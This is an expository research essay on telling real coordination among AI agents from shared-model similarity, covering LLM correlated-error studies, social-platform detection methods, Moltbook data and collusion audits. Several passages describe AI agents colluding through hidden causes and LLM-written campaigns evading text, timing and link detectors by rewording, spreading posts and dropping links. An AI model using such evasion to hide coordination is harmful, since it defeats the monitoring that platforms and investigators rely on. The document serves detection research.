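Two good agents will often agree simply because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They used data from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. Two models picking wrong options at random would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The average pair matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

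After Kim and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as accuracy, pairs of models from the same company matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

But random picking is a poor null model if some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70% of the models that miss a question, and the other two attract 15% each. Two independent models that both miss the question would then pick the same wrong answer 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5% of the time, rather than a third of the time. Tempting wrong answers could therefore explain much of the gap between 33% and 60%.

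Tempting wrong answers can't explain the agreement between every pair of models, however. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the roughly 3,000 HELM questions that both missed. Two Llama models from Meta, one apparently built on the other, matched on 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the Google and Writer models. But other pairs matched far less often on questions with the same tempting answers, so the most obvious explanation for the Google and Writer match is an undisclosed common origin.

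Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, turned this comparison with other pairs into a method. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two models that both miss a question choose the same wrong answer, then combined this with the pair's own error rates to set a baseline for the pair's agreement. Including the pair would let its own agreement raise the baseline. If the other 36 share the pair's habits, though, agreement caused by those habits will look normal against the baseline.

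Correlated errors are even harder to interpret when the same outcome determines whether both agents are right. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily stock recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, asking each model separately. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.96. But two analysts who always say Buy would have an error correlation of 1 even if they had never met, because they would be right and wrong on the same days.

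Comparing the recommendations themselves is more informative, as long as the comparison accounts for how often each model recommends Buy. Of 100 cases in calm markets in which all three models made a recommendation and the outcome was known, 97 were unanimous Buys, two had one Sell and one was a unanimous Sell, so five of the 300 recommendations were Sells. Independent models that recommended Sell this rarely would all recommend Buy about 95% of the time, so almost all of the 97% figure is explained by how often the models recommended Buy. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what each model's own mix of Buys and Sells predicts, averaged 0.64 over the whole sample, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is still considerable, but the estimate depends on a handful of Sells.

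*The Oracle's Fingerprint* has a similar problem. It compared forecasts from three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. It defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs of models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters.

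Both forecasters' errors on a question are measured against the same outcome, which makes the errors correlated. Suppose two forecasters ignore the question and each pick a probability uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Their forecasts have a variance of 1/12, and if half the questions resolve to yes, the outcomes have a variance of 1/4. The correlation between their errors is then (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75, even though their forecasts are unrelated. The three models forecast much better than this, so 0.75 is not the right baseline for them either. An analyst could remove the effect of the shared outcome by correlating the forecasts separately for questions that resolved to yes and questions that resolved to no. The analyst could also compute the error correlation for human forecasters on the same questions.

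### Adding difficulty to the null model

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* tests how much difficulty matters, using data from the same two leaderboards. (*Monoculture* here means that models agree more than they should.) Its null model comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. The probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly is

Φ(*a*ᵢθⱼ + *d*ᵢ),

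where θⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ measures how easy the question is, and *a*ᵢ measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Given these quantities, the null model assumes that the models' answers are independent.

The researchers estimated all three quantities from the answers. They then subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and correlated these residuals for every pair of models. If two models fail together only on questions that the null model already predicts will be hard, little correlation should remain.

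They did this for 72 models and 14,042 questions from HELM, and for 451 models and 11,994 questions from Hugging Face. For comparison, they also used three simpler methods that ignore differences in question difficulty: a version with difficulty held fixed and two measures from earlier studies, including the one Kim and colleagues used. All three showed widespread excess agreement. When the null model included difficulty, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

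This could mean that earlier studies mistook difficulty for monoculture, but the difficulty estimates come from the same models' answers. If every model misses a question because their training data all contained the same error, the procedure will classify the question as hard instead of detecting the shared flaw.

Human answers offer a way around this circularity. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 test items already had labels from 100 people, so Kohli could measure difficulty by how much people disagreed. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, much as researchers shuffle activity to look for coordinated social media accounts. This preserves each model's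 error rate at each level of difficulty but breaks any other link between models. The average correlation fell to 0.060, and none of 10,000 shuffles came close to 0.391.

With difficulty measured this way, most of the similarity remains. The two results are compatible because they come from different tasks and define difficulty differently. People and models may find different questions hard, in which case human disagreement is too weak a control. Kohli's difficulty bands were also coarse. Difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy relative to independent judges when Kohli used three bands, and 13.5% with ten.

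### How a uniform population hides its uniformity

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* also keeps the null model fixed and changes which AI models it is fitted to. When the null model that accounts for difficulty was fitted to OpenAI's models alone, they showed almost no excess agreement, although they probably share much of their design and training. As models from other companies were added, excess agreement appeared among the OpenAI models, even though their answers had not changed.

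They repeated the test with simpler programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The programs were 40 random forests (which each combine many decision trees), two logistic regressions and 15 small neural networks. The random forests looked independent when analyzed alone but looked correlated when analyzed with the other programs.

Excess agreement is hardest to measure when all the models are alike. If every model in the data misses the same questions, the procedure rates those questions as very hard, even if a different kind of model would find them easy. It then attributes the shared errors to difficulty and finds no excess agreement. Adding different kinds of models corrects the difficulty estimates.

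The paper proves a version of this point using a number *h*, which is larger when the questions and models are more varied. If two sets of estimated abilities and difficulties fit the data almost equally well, the distance between them is at most proportional to 1/√*h*. When there is little variety, very different difficulty estimates can fit the same answers, and each implies a different amount of excess agreement.

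An investigator could easily make this mistake with A and B. If every bidder in the market uses the same base model and the investigator estimates normal behavior from that market, the model's habits will look like features of the items for sale. For example, an item will seem to be worth little if the model's habits lead all the agents to bid low on it.

### Why agreement alone cannot prove coordination

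Difficulty is one hidden cause that can make independent agents agree. Theorem 1 of *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* shows that, for any number of agents that each choose between two options, one can construct a hidden cause that accounts for any pattern of agreement. Given that cause, the agents choose independently, however often each combination of choices occurs.

To prove this, suppose A's and B's agents both bid high in 45% of rounds and both bid low in 45%. In 5%, only A's agent bids high, and in another 5%, only B's does. Imagine a wheel with four sectors, one for each combination of bids, whose sizes match these frequencies. The wheel spins before each round, and each agent bids as the sector specifies. Anyone who sees where the wheel stopped already knows both bids, so A's bid provides no further information about B's, which is what it means for the bids to be independent given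 the hidden cause. The wheel reproduces the observed frequencies exactly, and for *m* agents it needs at most 2^*m* sectors.

In reality, the wheel might be the season, a news report that both agents read, or a quirk of a common base model. It might also be a secret key shared by two conspiring agents. The theorem establishes that the frequencies of joint choices fit a common cause as well as they fit coordination, so the frequencies alone cannot prove coordination. Collecting more rounds doesn't help, because the construction works even when the investigator knows the frequencies exactly. The theorem does not establish that an innocent cause exists.

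Despite the theorem, an investigator can still reject a more limited null model. The wheel can produce any pattern only because nothing restricts what it may represent. Suppose the null model allows A's and B's agents to respond only to the season, the item and the public listing, and the investigator can defend that list. If the agents match far more often than this model predicts, either they are coordinating or they share a cause that the list omits. Anyone who favors the second explanation can name the cause, and the investigator can check it. Private facts, such as the stock in B's warehouse, restrict the wheel even more, because few innocent causes could link them to A's bids.

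Restrictions like these have to come from knowledge of the agents and the market rather than from how well the model fits, because every additional hidden factor improves the fit. When the researchers let models have several kinds of ability instead of one, the remaining correlations on both leaderboards moved toward zero as the number of abilities grew. With two abilities, the Hugging Face models formed two clusters, which corresponded to developer and model family rather than to strengths in particular subjects. The researchers concluded that the second "ability" was shared origin, that the null model should not account for it, and that the Hugging Face models do show some monoculture. For HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or the set was too uniform to reveal monoculture.

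### The effective number of independent agents

A correlation is easier to grasp as a number of agents. Suppose *N* agents make errors with the same variance σ², and every pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is the sum of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, divided by *N*²:

[*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*σ²]/*N*² = σ²[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]/*N*.

The average error of *n* independent agents has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

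*n* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

If *r* is 0, ten agents count as ten. If *r* is 1, they count as one.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured these correlations for four small models on questions with one right and one wrong answer. Separate runs of Mistral's model had the most similar errors (*r* = 0.833). Ten such agents are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.833), or about 1.18, independent ones. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which here is 1.20. Across the four models, the average correlation was 0.679 between runs of the same model and 0.396 between different models. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.396 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

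Newer models show a similar pattern. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine providers that were current in mid-2026. The average error correlation was 0.464 on a mix of fairly easy tests and 0.382 on a harder test. At 0.464, the 15 models are equivalent to about two independent ones. Models from the same provider were only slightly more alike than models from different providers (0.528 against 0.459 on the easy mix, and 0.402 against 0.380 on the harder test).

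Agents that cannot influence one another can still have a low effective number, so a low number is not a sign of coordination. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The agents were separate runs and answered before seeing one another's answers, so they could not have influenced one another. Yet two answers from the same model to the same question had errors with a typical correlation of 0.906 across questions, which made 30 agents worth only about 1.1 independent ones. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the average error on each question in each run of the experiment, the correlation between agents on the same team was close to zero (between −0.010 and +0.032, depending on the model).

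The relevant correlation depends on the question. The 0.906 matters for deciding whether ten forecasts are better than one, because averaging can't remove an error that all ten share. A search for coordination needs the figure near zero, which measures whether one agent's deviation from its usual answer predicts another's.

The experiment also shows how the effect of a minor detail can look like coordination. When Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted only the average for each question, without separating the runs, the correlation between teammates reached 0.65 for one model. Different runs had used different versions of the instructions, and teammates shared a version. If the operators of A and B both adopted a new instruction template in the same week, their agents' bids could be correlated in the same way.

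The formula also uses only the correlations between pairs of agents, so it can miss how a larger group behaves. Suppose agents A and B each bid high or low by tossing a coin, and a third agent, C, bids high exactly when A and B match. Every pair of bids is uncorrelated, so the formula gives a count of three independent agents, yet any two bids determine the third. The three agents never all bid low, whereas independent agents would do so in one round out of eight. Chen also found a gap between group behavior and what pairs predict when testing 67 models on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

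### Choosing and reporting null models

The most useful comparison for A and B is with agents that resemble theirs but could not have coordinated with them. These could be agents on the same base model that bid in unrelated markets, or copies that the investigator runs separately on past auction records. The comparison should also include agents on other base models, so that estimates of normal behavior do not reflect only one model.

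An investigator who tests copies with the wrong version, settings or instructions may get the baseline badly wrong. Begin and colleagues found that one model's error correlation was 0.85 at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the answers are, and 0.54 at a higher one. Giving ten agents different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Preference optimization, which trains a model to favor preferred answers over rejected ones, raised it from 0.56 to 0.80 in one family of small models. If there are no suitable auctions to replay but A's and B's agents can be questioned, the investigator can ask them unrelated questions as a rough substitute. Tieman and Markou found that models whose open-ended answers had a similar structure tended to share more wrong answers on other tests, though the relationship was modest.

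AI agents can behave differently from human bidders without colluding, so a difference between them isn't enough to establish collusion. Comparisons with people can also be indirect. Kohli reports that panels of people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. To estimate the human figure, Kohli drew ten labels at random for each item from the pooled human answers. This method treats people as interchangeable, so it can't show whether two particular people tend to make the same mistakes.

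The investigator must also decide which shared causes to adjust for. Public facts that any competent bidder would use, such as the season or the item's condition, belong in the null model. The final sale price does not, because A and B may have lowered it together. Adjusting for it would then remove part of the effect the investigator is looking for. For the same reason, it is better to estimate an item's value from an outside appraisal or unrelated markets than from the suspects' bids.

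Whether the null model should include a common base model depends on what the investigator wants to find out. Someone who suspects a secret arrangement should include it, since agents can use the same product without conspiring. A seller who wants to know how much money the bidders' similarity costs them should leave it out. Shared training data are harder to account for because suppliers rarely disclose them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by gaps in the training data from errors caused by randomness in training. Retraining on the same data can fix the random errors but not the gaps. When agents on different base models repeatedly make the same mistake, a gap in training data common to those models is a plausible innocent cause.

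Reasonable people will make these choices differently, so the investigator should report results for several null models. Suppose A's and B's agents match in 84% of 400 rounds, and each bids high in 95% of busy-season rounds and 65% of quiet-season rounds. Suppose also that separately run copies of the two agents, given the correct instructions and the same auction records, match 81% of the time.

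| What the null model takes into account | Expected agreement | Excess agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often each agent bids high | 68% | 16 points |
| The season as well | 72.5% | 11.5 points |
| The common base model and auction records as well | 81% | 3 points |

With 400 independent rounds, the 84% figure has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the last row is consistent with no excess agreement. The real margin is probably wider, because neighboring rounds often resemble each other and so provide less information than independent ones, and because the 81% is itself an estimate. A report can fairly say that the agents match more often than the season explains, and that their common base model and shared information could account for the rest. This doesn't rule out coordination between A and B, because two agents could coordinate through habits that their copies also have.

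*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* recommends justifying the null models and the comparison group in advance and checking whether the conclusion holds under all of them. If it doesn't, as in this table, the investigator should look for the reason. Choosing in advance matters because an analyst who has already seen the bids could add hidden causes until any excess disappears, or create an excess by leaving out the season.

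## Finding coordinated accounts on social platforms

An investigator comparing the agents of A and B already has two suspects, but a social platform has to find its suspects among millions of accounts. Researchers have worked on this problem for years, and anyone searching a large population of AI agents is likely to borrow their methods. These methods compare the similarity between accounts with the similarity a null model predicts, so they depend on the same choices.

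### Coordination, inauthenticity and harm

Facebook introduced the term *coordinated inauthentic behavior* in 2018. The current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy of its parent company, Meta, defines *inauthentic behavior* as complex deception by a network of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups that the same person or people control. The deception must aim to mislead Meta or its users, or to evade enforcement of the rules. It counts as coordinated inauthentic behavior if it is particularly sophisticated, "false identities are central to the operation", and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or appear authentic. An earlier version of the policy also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate.

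This definition depends on who controls the accounts and whether they lie about it. A hundred fake accounts run by one person could meet it even if their posts had little in common, while agents from two firms that openly state whom they work for would not, however closely they coordinated.

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) points out that coordination, inauthenticity and harm are separate properties. Fans who agree to post a singer's hashtag at noon are coordinating, but they use their own names and hurt nobody. Someone who invents a name to ask about an embarrassing illness is inauthentic, but acts alone and does no harm. A person who threatens a neighbor under their real name does harm without coordination or pretense.

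Platforms sometimes act against coordinated harm even when most of the accounts are authentic. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) reports that Facebook added a policy in 2021 against *coordinated social harm*, meaning networks of mostly authentic users who organize to break its rules and cause harm. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021) reports that Facebook immediately used the policy to shut down much of a German network promoting the Querdenken conspiracy theory.

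Researchers often define "coordination" differently. Cinelli and colleagues define it as unexpected, suspicious or exceptional similarity between users, which could include two agents that match only because they share a base model. In their study of tweets about the 2019 British election, they ranked pairs of accounts by similarity and classified every account in the top 1% of pairs as coordinated. Because some pairs always fall in the top 1%, this method would label accounts as coordinated even if they had all acted independently.

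### From posts to a ranking of suspects

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) presents a general method for finding coordinated accounts. The method assumes that authentic users are somewhat independent, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical test of what counts as surprising.

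The investigator chooses which traces to compare by guessing how the accounts might be working together. Accounts that promote a website are likely to share links to it, while accounts that boost one another are likely to repost the same messages. Hashtags, images and posting times are other options. Silva and colleagues used retweets, hashtags and links. For each type of trace, they kept only items that at least ten accounts had used. They kept only accounts that had at least ten relevant posts and had used at least ten of those items.

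For each kind of trace, they counted how often each account used each item. An account's counts form a vector, which is a list of numbers with one entry per item.

*Weighting rare items.* Two accounts that share an obscure link are more suspicious than two that share the day's top story. Silva and colleagues therefore multiplied each count by ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a link that 900 posted gets a weight of 0.75, and a link that 10 posted gets 4.62.

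*Computing similarity.* The *cosine similarity* of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their weighted vectors **x** and **y**:

**x** · **y** / (‖**x**‖ ‖**y**‖).

The similarity between two accounts is 0 if they have no items in common and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions. Suppose two accounts each post one of the popular links and one of the rare links just described. Their similarity is 0.03 if they have only the popular link in common and 0.97 if they have only the rare link in common. Without weighting, it would be 0.5 in both cases.

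*Comparing with a null model.* Hashtag use can be recorded in a list with one row per use, with the account in one column and the hashtag in the other. Shuffling the hashtag column randomizes who used which hashtag but doesn't change how active each account is or how popular each hashtag is. Silva and colleagues approximated this shuffle with random draws, because repeating it in full would have taken too much computation. They drew 100,000 random similarities for each combination of activity levels. A real pair's *p-value* is the share of these that are at least as high as the pair's own similarity, with one added to both the number that qualify and the total so that the p-value is never zero.

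Data on a Cuban operation show why this step matters. Two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair, so random choices would rarely have made those accounts so alike. But it was above 0.9 for the more active pair, which means random choices would usually have made its accounts even more alike.

Activity raises similarity because two accounts that draw many hashtags from the same pool both end up with roughly the pool's mix. With only a few hashtags each, their mixes may differ widely by chance. Under the null model, the median similarity of equally active pairs rises from about 0.2 when each account has used ten hashtags to above 0.9 when each has used 500.

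Silva and colleagues conclude that the less active pair is likely coordinated and the other pair is not. Both conclusions are too strong. The busier pair's p-value, above 0.9, means that their similarity is no evidence of coordination, but two busy accounts run by the same person could easily have a p-value that high. For the less active pair, the problem is the number of comparisons. The researchers examined about 800,000 pairs that shared at least one hashtag. If everyone had chosen hashtags at random, roughly 8,000 of these pairs would have had p-values below 0.01. Fewer actually did, so a low p-value for one pair is only a reason to look closer.

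*Combining the evidence.* Several weak signals may be stronger evidence together. If a pair's p-values are 0.04 for hashtags, 0.05 for links and 0.1 for reposts, their product is 0.0002. Silva and colleagues compared multiplying the p-values with keeping only the lowest.

*Ranking accounts.* The version that performed best on average then multiplied an account's values across all the accounts with which it shared an item. The lower the product, the more suspicious the account. The product is useful only for ranking, because the traces and partners are not independent. It also makes well-connected accounts look more suspicious. For example, an account with ten partners scores about 0.001 even if each value is an unremarkable 0.5.

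### How well the ranking works

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine sets of Twitter data covering about 152,000 accounts. Each set included accounts that Twitter had attributed to an *information operation* (a campaign to manipulate public discussion) and control accounts that had posted on related topics at similar times.

They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen operation account ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen control. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one has 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75, but the results varied widely.

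| Dataset | Operation accounts ranked | Control accounts ranked | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venezuela 1 | 475 | 104 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 428 | 1,505 | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 227 | 358 | 0.93 |
| UAE | 2,822 | 450 | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 173 | 113 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 124 | 1,106 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 227 | 283 | 0.63 |
| Iran 1 | 313 | 416 | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 148 | 700 | 0.34 |

In the Iran 6 data, the method ranked the control account as more suspicious than the operation's account about two times out of three, which is worse than chance. A likely reason is that the null model ignores topics and communities, so ordinary people who share a narrow interest can look more coordinated than an operation whose accounts post about many things.

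Twitter labeled accounts as part of an operation but did not record which of them worked together. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) note in *TeleTwin* that labels based on platform takedowns are incomplete and biased toward what platforms already detect. For example, if Twitter had caught an operation through its shared links, a method that looks for shared links would do well on it. The controls could also include accounts from operations that Twitter missed.

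The activity filters also removed about half of the operation accounts and more than 96% of the controls. The results therefore apply to active accounts, in a sample where operation accounts are about as common as controls. Operation accounts would be much rarer on a real platform, so the same AUC would mean many more false positives for each account correctly flagged.

### How a control group changed the conclusion

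Ordinary users can also serve as the null model. Wang and colleagues reported that operations run by thirteen different states were interacting strategically. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the idea with data on 26 campaigns and added ordinary users who had discussed the same topics over the same period.

Some states appeared connected when the researchers looked only at the operations. Accounts working for Qatar, for example, seemed to exchange many retweets and replies with accounts working for Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. To judge whether this was unusual, Pantè and colleagues gave each account a suspiciousness score. The score is the share of the account's retweets that went to the other state's operation, multiplied by the ratio of those retweets to the number of posts that operation had published. An account that sends 10 of its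 20 retweets to an operation with 100 posts scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. One that sends 10 of its 1,000 retweets to an operation with 10,000 posts scores 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001.

They then tested whether operation accounts tended to score higher than the ordinary users. For Qatar and the Egypt–UAE group, the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. None of the 197 tests across all pairs of states and kinds of behavior was significant. People who discuss the same topics interact anyway, and the operations' accounts did so no more than others.

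This removes the evidence for joint operations but does not rule them out. The data included only 29 Qatari operation accounts, and a test that compares whole groups could miss a few accounts acting as go-betweens. The controls may also be a poor match, because the researchers selected them by hashtag, and a hashtag can cover a broader or narrower conversation than the operation's.

### Why agents on one base model can look coordinated

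The shuffled null model assumes that independent accounts choose items independently, given their activity and the items' popularity. A shared base model can break this assumption. Suppose 1,000 accounts each use 20 hashtags. Thirty are unconnected agents running on the same base model, which tends to label any story about floods #waterwatch. Each of the 30 uses that hashtag once, and no other account uses it.

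After a shuffle, each of these agents has about a 3% chance of getting #waterwatch, and any two have about a 0.09% chance of both getting it. In the real data, all 30 have it. Because the hashtag is rare, the weighting also counts it about five times as much as one that everybody uses. A few more shared habits like this would give the 30 agents very low p-values and make them look like a campaign.

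Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested an extreme case, in which almost every account runs on the same model. They simulated part of the messaging platform Telegram, where channels broadcast posts to subscribers. They used one LLM, Qwen2.5-72B, to simulate 100 channels covering the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran, and gave it a real channel's description and sample posts for each. They then added a campaign whose channels pushed the same invented story, and tried to find it with a detector for posts with similar meanings.

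The same detector had separated such campaigns perfectly in real Telegram data, but its AUC in the simulation was about 0.6. Catching 80% of the campaign's channels meant wrongly flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 others. A typical simulated channel scored about 40 times higher for similarity than a typical real one (6.1 against 0.14), although nobody had told it to cooperate with others.

The simulated channels also read the same official news posts and remembered only the last six hours, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the shared model and the shared feed. Still, agents that different firms build on one model and connect to one news service would be in a similar position to the simulated channels. The campaign channels also posted more unrelated material than those in the test on real data, which made them somewhat harder to find.

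Agents can also look like members of a campaign because they have read its posts. In each of two runs where ordinary channels in the simulation could see the campaign, 15 of them wrote their own posts repeating its story, while none did when they could not see it. The detector flagged roughly 65 ordinary channels in each of those two runs, including 11 that had repeated the story. Those 11 had picked up the claim from their feeds and were not working with anyone.

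Similar instructions also matter. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations in which ten LLM agents promoted a political candidate among 40 ordinary agents. The researchers varied how much the ten knew about one another and measured how similar their reposts were.

| What the campaign agents had | Similarity of reposts |
| --- | --- |
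| Only a common goal | 0.28 |
| A common goal and the names of their teammates | 0.31 |
| Regular joint strategy sessions as well | 0.35 |
| Ordinary agents, for comparison | 0.11 |

A common goal accounted for about 70% of the gap between ordinary agents and agents that planned together. An investigator who saw a similarity of around 0.3 would have little basis for telling teammates from strangers with the same instructions. However, the agents with only a common goal may not have been fully independent, because all ten knew a campaign hashtag that nobody else had at the start and could have recognized one another by it. Although they had no list of teammates, 82% of their reposts were of one another's messages.

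### How one operator's agents can look unrelated

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and miss real coordination, because an LLM can word every message differently and software can post each one at a different time. To test how this affects detection, Antonakaki and Ioannidis also inserted LLM-written campaigns of 5 to 20 channels into real data from up to 195 Telegram channels. Each campaign channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover.

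| What the detector looks for | AUC when the campaign makes no effort to hide it | AUC when it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 (each channel rewords the message) |
| Posts in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 (posts spread over six hours) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 (one vague message a day instead of four) |

A detector for shared links also worked perfectly until the campaign stopped posting links. An operator can avoid the detectors for text, timing and links with almost no effort. Comparing the meaning of posts is harder to defeat, and it worked even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

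Despite an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94 for quiet campaigns, on average at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. Most real channels ranked below the campaign, which kept the AUC high, but a few that relay the same news agencies ranked above it and filled the top of the list. For the hardest campaign to find, a threshold that caught 80% of its channels also flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, but none of the eight Israeli channels. A platform that acted on such a list would remove channels from some political communities far more often than from others.

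Real operators do not always hide their coordination well. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, tested several detectors on 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts, including cryptocurrency scams. The bots varied their text but kept amplifying one another's posts. Detectors were scored by *F1*, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most of the coordinated accounts and flags few others. A detector of shared retweets and a detector of synchronized activity both scored 0.99, while one based on hashtags scored 0.34.

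The same detectors did much worse on 32 information operations, with average scores of 0.53 for retweets, 0.56 for hashtags and 0.76 for activity. Operation accounts made up half of each sample, so flagging everyone would have scored 0.67. The ChatGPT test was easier because its human accounts came from four older collections, whereas the controls in the information operation tests had discussed similar topics at the same time as the operation accounts.

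Ariyarathne and colleagues did better with a classifier that measures how each account's behavior changes over time. It averaged 0.88 on the information operations and reached 0.97 on Iran 6, where the ranking by Silva and colleagues had failed. But it was trained on accounts labeled as belonging to operations or not, and an investigator facing a new group of agents may have no such labels.

### Timing on a network of AI agents

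Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provided a test outside the laboratory. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts had written about 32% of the comments on the site. The wording of their comments did not suggest that the accounts were connected. Comments by the same account in this group had an average similarity of 0.157, compared with 0.258 for typical accounts, and comments by different accounts in the group were no more alike.

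Their timing was much more revealing. On the 877 posts where at least two of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Almost all of their comments with usable times came on February 5, and then all four practically stopped. Li concluded that one operator ran them, probably with a script that went through the posts and commented from each account in turn.

The short gaps alone would be weaker evidence. Each account was posting thousands of comments that day, and two unrelated scripts that both reply to every new post would also leave comments close together. Unrelated scripts would be less likely to start and stop together, as all four accounts did, although even this could happen if the site had briefly lifted a limit on commenting. Li acknowledges that the varied wording could also mean several operators were involved.

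Timing can also make independent agents look coordinated. Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. If two strangers happen to start their agents at the same time on a four-hour cycle, the agents may post together six times a day. Both may also reply to whatever is at the top of the page.

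Such coincidences can end up in the data that researchers use to build detectors. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) records a coordination episode on Moltbook whenever at least five agents comment on or upvote the same post within ten minutes. The researchers counted 5,479 such episodes in 30 days. When they excluded accounts known to do maintenance for the platform, the number of coordinated posts in their comparison fell from 5,479 to 2,375.

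Mukherjee and colleagues also report that coordinated posts received about six times as much early engagement as similar posts. This is partly circular, because they used bursts of engagement to classify posts as coordinated. To train detectors, they label a post as suspicious if the platform marked it as spam and it drew a burst of activity. They call these labels weak and say that nobody has checked them independently. A detector trained on these labels might recognize bursts around spam, but it would not learn to tell whether accounts were following a shared plan or only running on the same schedule.

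### Choosing traces that a shared model cannot explain

Many of these difficulties come from using traces that a base model influences, such as wording, topics and hashtags. Other traces are more informative. In one case study, Pacheco and colleagues looked for Twitter accounts that had used the same username at different times. Only one account can have a username at a time, so another can take it only after the first gives it up. In March 2017, 23 accounts took the same username within five days, which neither popular news nor similar taste explains well.

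Shared login credentials, payment details or servers can connect AI agents whose posts look unrelated. A shared server is weaker evidence if it belongs to a large cloud company, since thousands of unrelated customers may use it.

Investigators who can see only public behavior still need a comparison group of similar but unconnected agents. On a site like Moltbook, it is hard to be sure that any two agents are unconnected. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but Li recounts that security researchers at the company Wiz examined a database the site had left unsecured and found only about 17,000 human accounts behind them.

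## Auditing one agent's prices

Sometimes an investigator has only one seller's history of prices and sales, with no population of agents to search and no records from rivals. Two audits can use that history alone. One measures how far the seller's profit is above the competitive level. The other checks whether the seller passed up profit that a competing firm would have taken. Both audits also apply to bidders such as A and B, though researchers developed them for sellers.

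### Measuring the level of profit

The *collusion index* places a profit on a scale that runs from competition to monopoly:

Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

At 0, sellers earn what they would in competition, and at 1, they earn what they would if one company owned them all. Competitive prices here are those that would result from a single round of play, in which no seller could gain by changing its own price alone.

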